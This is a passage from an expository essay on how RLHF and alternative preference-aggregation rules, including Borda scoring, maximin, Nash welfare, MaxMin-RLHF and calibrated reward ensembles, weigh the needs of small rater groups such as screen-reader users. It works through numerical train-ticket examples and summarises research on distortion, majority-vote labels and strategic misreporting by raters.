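A developer can often change what is on offer instead of either accepting people's low expectations or overruling them. It can let people use a better version for a few weeks and then ask again what they prefer. It can also test their comprehension, as Schmutz did with easy-to-read text. Trying something new shapes preferences too, so the trial should include the old version and leave the final choice to the user. If a deaf patient has worked with both a skilled deaf interpreter and a computer-generated signer, and still wants the computer at the doctor's because no stranger will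 be in the room, the developer has no good reason to overrule them.

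## How standard training combines conflicting preferences

The developer turns the raters' choices into one score per response, and the method it uses determines whose preferences prevail. The usual method is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score, r, and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters pick one response over the other:

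P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95 percent.

Training looks for the scores that make a total penalty, called the loss, as small as possible. Each comparison adds more to it the less likely the model thought the actual winner was:

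Loss = sum over all comparisons of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser)))

A comparison adds 0.05 to the loss if the model gave the winner a 95 percent chance, and 3.0 if it gave the winner a 5 percent chance.

Raters with different needs break the formula's assumption that everyone shares the same scores, but training still produces scores.

### The voting rule behind the scores

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what those scores mean. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as whether the rater uses a screen reader. They proved that, with unlimited data and a reward model free to give each response any score, training ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen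 alternative. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda's 18th-century election rule, in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below them.

Suppose training slightly raises one response's reward, which makes the model predict more wins for it against every alternative. The loss falls if the model was predicting too few wins for that response overall, and rises if it was predicting too many. At the best fit, therefore, each response's average predicted win rate against the alternatives equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher reward always means more predicted wins against the same alternatives, so the response with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward.

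Real reward models only approximate this result. They compute every score from the same set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a simple case in which every rater prefers one of two responses, but the reward model scores it lower. The number of raters per comparison also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single rater labels each comparison, presumably because that rater's choice is the only vote.

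Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would slightly rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is a little more convenient for richer students but deprives poorer students of information they need to plan how to pay for college. If 80 percent of the customers are well off, leaving the grant out has a Borda score of 0.8 and mentioning it has a score of 0.2, even though mentioning it does more good on average.

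### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to compare train tickets. Response A is a table drawn with dashes and spaces, which a screen reader turns into gibberish. Response B is plain text, and response C is text with an optional table. Of 100 raters, 95 are sighted and 5 use screen readers. The values below are invented and range from 0 to 1.

| Response | Value to a sighted rater | Value to a screen-reader user | Average value | Borda score |
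|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: visual table | 0.60 | 0 | 0.570 | 0.95 |
| B: plain text | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.596 | 0.05 |
| C: text with optional table | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.603 | 0.50 |

The Borda scores rest on the assumption that everyone always picks the response they value more. The 95 sighted raters choose the visual table (A) over both alternatives, so its score is 0.95. C gets 0.50 because everyone prefers it to exactly one of the other two. A wins by a wide margin even though it has the lowest average value. Plain text comes last, although it is almost as good as C on average.

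Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices gives A a score about 2.31 higher than C's, and C a score higher than B's by the same amount. The model predicts that A beats C 91 percent of the time and B 99 percent of the time. A actually beats each of them 95 percent of the time, so both predictions are wrong, but their average is right, as the proof requires.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda scores rank responses in the same order as average value if people's departures from each response's average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. This may be roughly true of many tastes, but it is false for an access need, because nearly everyone values the visual table at 0.60 and a few people value it at 0, while no one values C below 0.59.

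### When a compromise wins

Borda's rule has a reputation for protecting minorities. Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, rank it among the three most protective rules they studied, because a bare majority can't force through its first choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule tends to pick a compromise that no group strongly objects to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the rule can give too little weight to what a majority intensely wants.

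Borda scoring does help large minorities. Suppose only 60 of the 100 raters are sighted and the other 40 rank C first and A last. C, the compromise, then wins with a Borda score of 0.70 to A's 0.60, whereas A would win a simple majority vote.

A group of 5 percent is in a much weaker position. Kondratev and Nesterov show that, with m options, any majority larger than (m − 1)/m always gets its first choice. With three options that threshold is two-thirds, which the sighted raters far exceed. Five percent of raters can affect the outcome only if there are about 20 options or more. Blocking an unusable response usually matters most to someone with an access need, but these raters can't be sure of blocking the response they like least, because under Borda's rule that takes more than half the voters.

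A larger set of options helps C because Borda's rule counts places in each rater's ranking. With three responses, the 95 sighted raters each put C one place below A, and the 5 screen-reader users each put it one place above, so C finishes 90 places behind A. If the set gains 19 responses that sighted raters like less than C and that screen-reader users rank between C and A, C is still 95 places behind A among sighted raters. But each screen-reader user now puts C 20 places above A, which puts it 100 places ahead in that group, and C wins.

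A chatbot can easily generate 22 responses, but all 19 new ones have to work better with a screen reader than the visual table does. If most of them are more visual tables, C falls further behind. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies of a response can change the scores, and that the number of copies depends partly on what the model writes. If the starting model often produces tables, it will tend to supply more of them for comparison, so Borda's rule probably protects atypical users least where that model already serves them badly.

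The rule also rewards tactical answers. If C is A's strongest rival, a rater who wants A to win can choose B over C, even though they prefer C, to make C less likely to win.

### From scores to behavior

The last step of training can widen a majority's lead. Suppose the original model gives only responses A and B, each half the time. Since 95 percent of raters choose A, the Bradley–Terry formula sets A's reward above B's by ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94.

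In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyze, the trained model gives each response with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(β × reward)

where β is the tilt strength, which rises as the developer loosens the penalty for drifting from the original model. At a tilt strength of 1, the odds are 19 to 1 and the model gives A 95 percent of the time, matching the raters' choices. At 2, the odds are 19², or 361, to 1, and the share rises to 99.7 percent. A screen-reader user would then get the usable answer about once in 362 requests. Researchers call this narrowing toward a few favored responses "preference collapse".

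### What noisy raters reveal

The outcome can change if raters are less consistent. Suppose each rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own values and multiplying the gap between the two responses' values by a scale, s. The larger s is, the more consistently raters pick the response they value more. At s = 1, a sighted rater picks A 50.5 percent of the time, because their values for A and B, 0.60 and 0.58, are nearly equal. A screen-reader user picks A 28.9 percent of the time. Across all 100 raters, A wins 0.95 × 0.505 + 0.05 × 0.289, or 49.4 percent, of comparisons, so B wins slightly more often.

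Sighted raters hardly care, so their choices almost cancel out, and the five people who care a lot determine the result. At this scale, the three responses also end up in the right order, with C first and A last.

A developer shouldn't rely on this effect. Telling 49.4 percent apart from an even split takes about 28,000 comparisons of the same two responses, although a reward model can partly compensate by learning from similar pairs. The example also assumes, implausibly, that screen-reader users pick gibberish over plain text more than a quarter of the time. If they always chose B, A would win as long as sighted raters chose it at least 52.7 percent of the time. With the values in the table, sighted raters reach that level once the scale is a little above 5.

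### How much value can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage in the worst case. It defines a training method's distortion as the highest average value any model could achieve, divided by the average value the method's model achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method can lose half the available value.

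They prove that some loss is unavoidable if each rater makes only one comparison. Whatever method the developer uses, its distortion is at least

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

where s is the same scale of consistency. This comes to 1.08 at a scale of 1 and 5.0 at a scale of 10. More consistent raters make the worst case worse, because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

An example shows where the factor of five comes from. Suppose the scale is 10, 95 raters get a value of 0.011 from response A and nothing from B, and 5 raters get a value of 1 from B and nothing from A. A wins 50.1 percent of comparisons, even though B's average value is nearly five times as high. As in the earlier paperclip example, you can't tell from the percentage alone which response is better.

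Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of Borda's rule is at least about s when s is large, which is twice this minimum, and that it could grow as fast as s². With the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s or even have no limit.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, is more reassuring. It studies a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, and traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses raters compared and those the starting model tends to produce. Without a mismatch, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible method, and the paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer that reuses comparisons of an older model's responses will have some mismatch, but it is unclear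 how much.

Both analyses measure average value, which can hide what happens to a small group. In the ticket example, choosing A instead of C gives a ratio of only 1.06 (0.603/0.570), even though five people receive an answer they can't use. If the group were one person in 1,000, shutting it out completely would lower the average by at most 0.001.

### Majority-vote labels

Developers often ask several raters about the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. With three raters drawn at random, a view that 5 percent of people hold wins only if at least two of them hold it. The chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7 percent. Screen-reader users make 5 percent of the choices in the ticket example but would determine only 0.7 percent of the labels. With five raters per pair, their share falls to 0.1 percent.

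The reward gap between A and B then grows from 2.94 to 4.92, and the model gives A 99.3 percent of the time even at a tilt strength of 1. Halpern and colleagues note that if the labels reflect the true majority on every pair, training follows Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. Copeland's rule ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win and ignores the margins.

Larger groups lose influence too. Disabled people were 16.5 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers in Rechkemmer and Yin's survey, and at that rate they would be the majority on only 7 percent of three-person panels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, cites an earlier argument that when the people targeted by a statement are a minority of the raters, the majority may be systematically wrong about it. This could happen with ableist comments, since disabled raters found them more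 toxic than other people did.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how majority voting affects a trained model. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, then trained seven fairly small models on different versions of the ratings. Majority-vote labels reduced toxicity by 0.158 on the study's scale, while keeping every rating reduced it by 0.242, or 53 percent more, and keeping only unanimous ratings reduced it by 0.039.

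Keeping every rating also gives a model more data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229 even though it leaves one label per response, just as majority voting does. The result is only indirect evidence about minorities, because another AI model scored the toxicity and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily serve a small group better. Ali and colleagues did not examine disability.

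Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that picking one winner also discards responses that most people would accept. They recruited 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts. Three people judged the three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three people.

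That percentage is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65 percent of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have passed the same test. The study is good evidence that its participants often found several answers acceptable, which a forced choice would have hidden, but weak evidence of consensus on particular responses. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model, and an ordinary one would give two similarly popular responses similar scores instead of discarding one.

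### Looking for hidden disagreement

Disagreement is common in real preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets and found that raters diverged on 39 percent of the pairs in one and 24 percent in the other. Length and format were frequent causes, and both can make a response unusable for some people. The public version of the second dataset omitted the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone training on it would have missed some cases where an access need might show up. Standard reward models were about as confident on divided pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

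Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the scores follow a bell curve, described by its mean and spread. Developers can take a wide spread as a sign that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects how good the response is.

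They tested the idea on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but they didn't tell the model which ratings were which. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses. The share was 89 percent for a model trained only on the helpfulness ratings, 77 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings, and 53 percent for one trained on both. The drop with mixed ratings showed that the method had detected the hidden difference.

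The spread can also guide training. When the researchers ranked responses by a pessimistic estimate, near the bottom of each range, one version of the model preferred the harmful response for 13 percent of the prompts designed to provoke one, down from 32 percent, and recognized helpful responses as well as before. In the ticket example, a pessimistic estimate would greatly lower the visual table's score if the model had learned that some people can't use it.

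Learning a distribution of scores for each response from comparisons is difficult. If raters choose A over B 95 percent of the time, the model can fit the data with either a small gap in means and a narrow spread or a large gap and a wide spread. Only comparisons with other responses can help tell these apart.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well such models identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. They measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that divided raters as more divisive than a randomly chosen one on which they agreed, so guessing scores 0.5. Standard reward models trained on the two datasets scored between 0.44 and 0.49. A version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method scored 0.55 and 0.57, and Zhang and colleagues' own versions scored between 0.58 and 0.65. A developer who relied on even these better methods would miss many disputes.

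A rare need is even harder to detect, because the raters may not disagree. If 5 percent of raters use screen readers, 81 percent of four-person panels will include none of them. Even when the spread of ratings is measured correctly, it doesn't show what people disagree about. The visual table is worth 0.60 to most people and nothing to 5 percent, which gives it the same spread as a joke that half the raters value 0.26 less than the other half do.

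## Aggregation rules that protect small groups

In the train-ticket example, standard training favors response A, the visual table, although five of the 100 raters can't use it. Changing that outcome requires a different rule for combining preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that this raises questions that ordinary RLHF lets developers avoid: which rule to use, what it guarantees, and whether raters can manipulate it.

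### Average utility, maximin and Nash welfare

Three alternative rules start from the value u that each of n people gets from a response:

Average utility = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Maximin score = the average value in the group that gets the least

Nash welfare = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

The developer picks the response with the highest result. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, favors evenness because one very low value pulls down the product. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but multiplying the values for one person from each half gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second.

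The table applies the rules to the ticket example. For Nash welfare, it shows the 100th root of the product, which is easier to read than the product itself and ranks the responses in the same order.

| Response | Average utility | Maximin score | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: visual table | 0.570 | 0 | 0 |
| B: plain text | 0.596 | 0.58 | 0.593 |
| C: text with optional table | 0.603 | 0.59 | 0.601 |

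C ranks first under all three rules, provided the developer can measure these values and compare them between people. A scores zero under maximin and Nash welfare because screen-reader users get nothing from it. A has the lower average utility only because C lowers each sighted rater's utility by just 0.01. If that reduction were more than about 0.045, A would have the higher average. If screen-reader users were one person in 1,000 instead of one in 20, the limit would be about 0.00085. Maximizing average utility therefore protects a very small group only when doing so takes almost nothing from other people.

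The outcome also depends on whether the developer multiplies one value per person or one per group. With one per group, B beats C by 0.522 to 0.502, because the five screen-reader users together count as much as the 95 sighted raters.

Maximin can hurt a small group when the majority is the worst-off group. Under C, the sighted majority gets 0.59 while screen-reader users get 0.85. A trained model can vary its answers, so it can raise the lowest score by giving everyone the visual table 30 percent of the time. Both groups then average about 0.593, a gain of 0.003 for sighted users, but screen-reader users get gibberish whenever the model gives the visual table.

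Choices between two responses don't supply the values these rules need. A developer could ask raters to score each response, but one person's 60 out of 100 may mean something different from another's. Suppose screen-reader users score cautiously and give every response half its true value. Maximin then switches to B, because C appears to be worth only 0.425 to them. Average utility still picks C. Nash welfare does too, because halving a person's values shrinks every response's product by the same factor.

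### A group of one in 1,000

Suppose the population also includes one person in 1,000 with a different need, who gets 0.10 from C and at most 0.10 from A or B. A new response, D, gives this person 0.11 and everyone else 0.30. Maximin now picks D, because 0.11 is higher than 0.10. In a population of 1,000, one person gains 0.01 and the other 999 lose a total of about 303. Average utility falls from 0.602 to 0.300.

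C still wins under both average utility and Nash welfare, but under Nash welfare a tiny change in a utility near zero can reverse the result. If C were worth 0 to this person and D were worth 0.01, C's product would be zero and D would win. If C were worth 0.001 to them instead, C would win by a wide margin, and a developer will rarely be able to tell 0 from 0.001.

A standard formula covers these three rules and the range between them. It replaces each person's value u with u^ρ/ρ before averaging. At ρ = 1 this is average utility, as ρ approaches 0 it ranks responses as Nash welfare does, and as ρ goes to −∞ it approaches maximin. In the example, the choice switches from C to D at about ρ = −7, so a developer can give the worst-off a lot of priority without accepting D. How much priority they should get is an ethical question that the formula can't settle.

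*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses an adjustable rule of this kind to decide which feedback to collect on a limited budget, and gives chosen groups extra weight. It adds a small constant to every value so that a single zero doesn't decide the outcome. It shows that maximizing average utility can leave some groups' requirements unmet even when the budget could have met them all.

### Nash learning from human feedback

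Nash learning from human feedback has little in common with Nash welfare except the name. It doesn't need measured values, only the share of raters who prefer one response to another. The developer looks for the model π that does best against its toughest rival π′:

Choose π to maximize the minimum, over all π′, of P(π beats π′)

P is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the response from π. In practice, developers approximate the answer by training a model against versions of itself.

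Nash learning is useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank a table above a list and a list above a paragraph. Another third rank the list first, then the paragraph, then the table, and the rest rank the paragraph first, then the table, then the list. Two-thirds then prefer the table to the list, two-thirds the list to the paragraph, and two-thirds the paragraph to the table. Any single winner would be arbitrary, so Nash learning trains the model to use each format a third of the time.

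Where majority preferences don't form a circle, Nash learning follows the majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if one response beats every other in a majority vote, the method's solution always gives that response. In the ticket example this is A, which 95 percent of raters prefer to either alternative. Nash learning can also serve a large minority worse than standard training does. If 40 of the 100 raters ranked C first and A last, Borda scoring would choose C, but Nash learning would choose A because A would still win every majority vote.

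Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning nevertheless has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility when each rater makes one comparison. A method can have this guarantee and still give five people in 100 an unusable answer, because that barely lowers the average.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule that reflects groups in proportion to their size. Like distributionally pluralistic models, this rule might suit differences of opinion but not access needs.

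### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, made an early and influential attempt to apply the maximin rule to language models. They begin with a proof that a single reward model must misrepresent a distinctive group. In simplified notation, their bound is:

Mismatch ≥ distinctiveness × (1 − group's share) / (4 × feature limit)

The mismatch is the distance between the pooled reward model's settings and those of a model that fits the group perfectly. Distinctiveness is how far the group's choices differ from a reference group's, minus the largest such difference for any other group. The feature limit caps the size of the numbers that describe a response.

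The bound rises as the group's share falls, but it soon levels off. The factor (1 − share) is 0.5 for half the population, 0.95 for 5 percent and 0.999 for one person in 1,000. The formula therefore can't show that the rarest groups fare much worse than other small groups. They still may, because the bound is only a minimum. If another group differs from the reference group just as much, distinctiveness is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any mismatch. This could easily happen in a population with many unusual needs.

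The proposed remedy has two stages. First, the developer chooses how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each. An algorithm assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Second, the developer trains the language model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model.

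In a small experiment, 80 percent of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones. A model trained with a single reward wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the maximin version wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with opposing preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices but only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

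Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained models won by each group's standards. Where the groups differed in size, the larger group's figure comes first.

| Pair of groups | Single reward, ten-to-one data | Single reward, evenly split data | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1% / 45.1% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
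| Second | 54.0% / 46.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| Third | 56.0% / 45.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

Maximin raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the ten-to-one models without lowering the majority's. But the maximin models seem to have learned from groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that column, the second group gained 8, 2 and 3 points, and with only 50 test questions, gains that small could be due to chance.

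The clustering test has the same limitation. The algorithm sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds, but the test used 60 raters split evenly between two groups. Its success doesn't show that it could find one unusual rater among 1,000.

### When the minority has little data

The group that most needs protection also supplies the least data for its reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF approached parity between the groups only once the minority reached about 20 percent.

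Their alternative learns a set of traits, such as brevity or correctness, from everyone's choices. Each group's reward model is a weighting of those traits, so a small group's data only have to determine the weights. The table shows the minority's average score on two tasks. The last row gives the result for a maximin model that was given everyone's true scores.

| Minority's share | Film reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Film reviews: shared traits | Math: MaxMin-RLHF | Math: shared traits |
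|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True scores known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. In math, the original method did better than sharing traits once the minority reached 15 percent. Both methods still fell well short of the last row.

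The experiments favored sharing because Mukherjee and colleagues built a common preference into each task. For example, both groups liked short film reviews, and both wanted correct answers in math. Screen-reader users also share most of their preferences with other people, such as wanting the right train times. But if no one else's choices depend on whether a table makes sense when read aloud, the shared traits may not include that property, and then no weighting of those traits could represent the need.

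*APPA* (2026) tries to fix a problem with maximin training, which uses only the worst-off group's reward at each step, so learning can stall once that group improves. *APPA* gives every group some weight, with more for those that have done badly so far, and returns to a plain average when the rewards are nearly equal. It measures success partly with a fairness index that reaches 1 when all groups get identical rewards. A model that served everyone equally badly would also score 1, so the index is informative only alongside the rewards.

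*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) aims for every group to do about as well as it would under the fixed mix of responses that suits it best, even when one person belongs to several groups. The developer has to name the groups in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover a need that nobody has listed.

Methods such as MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning are still fairly new, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of their links to social choice theory as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

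### Matching the split without naming groups

A developer can also keep the disagreement without working out who disagrees. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the models that prefer one matches the share of people who prefer it:

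Calibration error = average of (models' share − people's share)²

Two reward models would fit the ticket example perfectly. One has a weight of 0.95 and ranks A first, then C, then B. The other has a weight of 0.05 and ranks them in reverse.

The method needs several raters per pair but no information about who they are. The developer trains one reward model to match the raters' split on each pair, trains another on the first one's errors, and adjusts the weight given to each model. The developer can then use each reward model to train a separate language model. With these language models, the developer can show users several answers, let them pick the model that suits them, or choose a model at random according to the weights.

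The researchers tested this on four datasets, comparing sets of up to eight reward models with the best possible single model that always sides with the majority. Two to four reward models were enough to match the raters' splits more closely than that model did, and the gains tapered off at around six. This is a fairly easy test, because the single model treats every 60–40 split as unanimous. But the reward models also ranked new responses differently from each other, so they weren't just copies.

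Because the method squares errors, leaving out a small group adds very little error. If the developer dropped the screen-reader model from the ticket example, the error would be only 0.05², or 0.0025. Dropping a group that makes up 0.1% of the population would add 0.001², or 0.000001. A set of reward models can therefore be very well calibrated overall and still leave out a small group entirely.

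*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* also proves that developers can remove "outlier" reward models, which disagree with most people unusually often, without losing much calibration. This is meant to exclude extreme views, but in the ticket example the screen-reader model could easily count as an outlier, because it disagrees with a random rater 95 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the majority's model. Over a whole dataset it would look less extreme, because screen-reader users agree with others about most things. Even so, developers should check which preferences an outlier represents before removing it.

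Without rater identities, the developer also can't tell whether two preferences come from the same people. If 5 percent of people choose plain text and 5 percent choose short steps, the splits look the same whether those are one group or two. But someone who needs both is helped only if one version of the model offers both.

### Rater groups and rating scales

Experiments with human raters show that the choice of rater group can affect a trained model. Ali and colleagues found that gender, politics and race were associated with how their American and German raters scored responses. Men had 18 percent lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27 percent higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44 percent higher for Black raters than for white raters.

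The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's ratings. Models trained on liberal raters scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives, and models trained on white raters scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters.

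GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores, so the emotional awareness score reflects only that model's assessment. Black users might not agree that the model trained on Black raters' feedback was worse. A similar disagreement could arise with disability if a judge that gives neat tables high scores marked down a model trained on screen-reader users' feedback.

Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales. Training on five-point ratings reduced it by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. Finer scales probably helped because they capture some preference intensity, but the yes-or-no version also had less data because it left out all the neutral ratings.

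How disagreement was handled mattered more, as the earlier comparison showed. Using only one rater's answer reduced toxicity by 0.146, almost as much as majority voting.

Ali and colleagues recorded age, gender, country, ethnicity and politics, but not disability. They also removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving suspiciously uniform answers. These checks shouldn't have excluded careful screen-reader users, since they were in plain text and penalized speed instead of slowness. But the study admitted only people with an approval rating above 95 percent on Prolific, which could have excluded disabled workers whose earlier work had been unfairly rejected.

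### Why disability strains group-based methods

None of these experiments identified disabled people among the raters. Chakraborty and colleagues used simulated groups, as did Mukherjee and colleagues. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* used three datasets of human choices and one of AI-generated scores, and ignored who the raters were. Ali and colleagues studied real people, but grouped them by gender, politics and ethnicity. The other results are mostly mathematical and apply to groups in the abstract. We can therefore only infer how well any of the methods would work for disabled people, and there are several reasons for doubt.

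Clustering finds the differences that explain the most choices, and a rare access need explains few. Suppose 5 percent of raters use screen readers and formatting matters in one pair out of ten. The need affects 0.5 percent of all choices. If half the raters like short answers and length matters in half the pairs, that preference affects 25 percent. An algorithm that divides raters into two groups will separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones, and put screen-reader users in both.

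Looking for more groups helps only up to a point. If only one rater has a particular access need, an algorithm could put that person in a separate group, but it couldn't distinguish the need from a personal preference, such as a liking for exclamation marks.

Disabilities also overlap, but MaxMin-RLHF assigns each rater to exactly one group. If 2 percent of people use a screen reader, 2 percent need instructions in short steps, and the two are unrelated, one person in 2,500 needs both. If MaxMin-RLHF puts that person in the screen-reader group, they get instructions that a screen reader can read aloud but that are too long for them to use. The group's average reward may still be high, so maximin training won't correct this.

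People's needs also change. Someone whose sight is worse in the evening may choose a table in the morning and plain text at night. The algorithm assigns each rater to the group that fits most of their choices, so it will treat the evening choices as mistakes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* avoids this problem because it doesn't tie preferences to people. It also objects to fixed groups more broadly, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

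Asking raters whether they use a screen reader is more reliable than relying on an algorithm to discover it. A developer can then form overlapping groups and update them when people's answers change. But, like screening during recruitment, asking can't find needs that nobody has thought to ask about.

### Exaggerating to gain influence

Rules that respond to how much people care also reward them for exaggerating. In the ticket example, the five screen-reader users slightly prefer plain text (B) to text with an optional table (C). If they report that C is worth 0.55 to them instead of 0.85, B wins under average utility, maximin and Nash welfare. Sighted raters could do more damage under average utility. If they reported that B and C are each worth only 0.50 to them, the visual table (A) would win. Maximin would prevent this, because A still scores zero as long as screen-reader users answer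 honestly.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) proves that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under MaxMin-RLHF and under a method that maximizes average utility. In the worst case for the second method, one dishonest rater can make the trained model almost worthless to people overall by pretending to care strongly about a feature of the responses that matters to nobody.

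An honest rater with a rare need can look much like a manipulative one in the data. A screen-reader user, for example, cares strongly about a property that other raters ignore, and a filter built to catch manipulation might remove that user's answers about it.

Preventing all manipulation also limits how well a method can perform. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a classic voting theorem to show that if no rater can ever gain by lying, the method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. With k raters, such a method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average value.

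Under one proposed compromise, the developer estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, takes the median weight for every feature, and trains the model on a cautious estimate of the result. Under certain assumptions, and with enough varied data from each rater, raters gain little from lying because an extreme report barely moves a median.

Using the median of raters' weights prevents a small group from manipulating the outcome, but it also prevents an honest minority from influencing it. If 95 raters give no weight to whether a response can be read aloud and five give it a weight of 10, the average weight is 0.5 but the median is zero, and the five don't get an answer they can use.

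Deliberate misreporting may be rare among paid raters, who seldom know how the developer will combine their answers and have little to gain from one model's behavior. The risk would grow if a company announced that it gave small groups extra weight, since people would then have a reason to claim membership. Requiring medical proof would deter false claims, but also many honest ones. For access needs, the developer can often test the model's response instead of verifying the rater's claim. For example, running the visual table through a screen reader shows whether it comes out as gibberish.

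## Which rare preferences deserve extra weight

A developer who can give small groups more influence still has to decide which groups should have it. Rarity can't justify extra weight by itself. People who need keyboard instructions are rare, but so are people who want every answer in rhyme and people who want help stalking someone. This is the strongest objection to borrowing from inclusive design, because some people want a chatbot to help them hurt somebody, while few want a ramp for that purpose.

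### Needs, values, tastes and harmful wishes

Suppose a woman with photosensitive epilepsy asks a chatbot never to use flashing in the animations it makes. This is an access need, because a flashing animation could give her a seizure. Her request should outweigh the preferences of any number of people who find flashing a little livelier.

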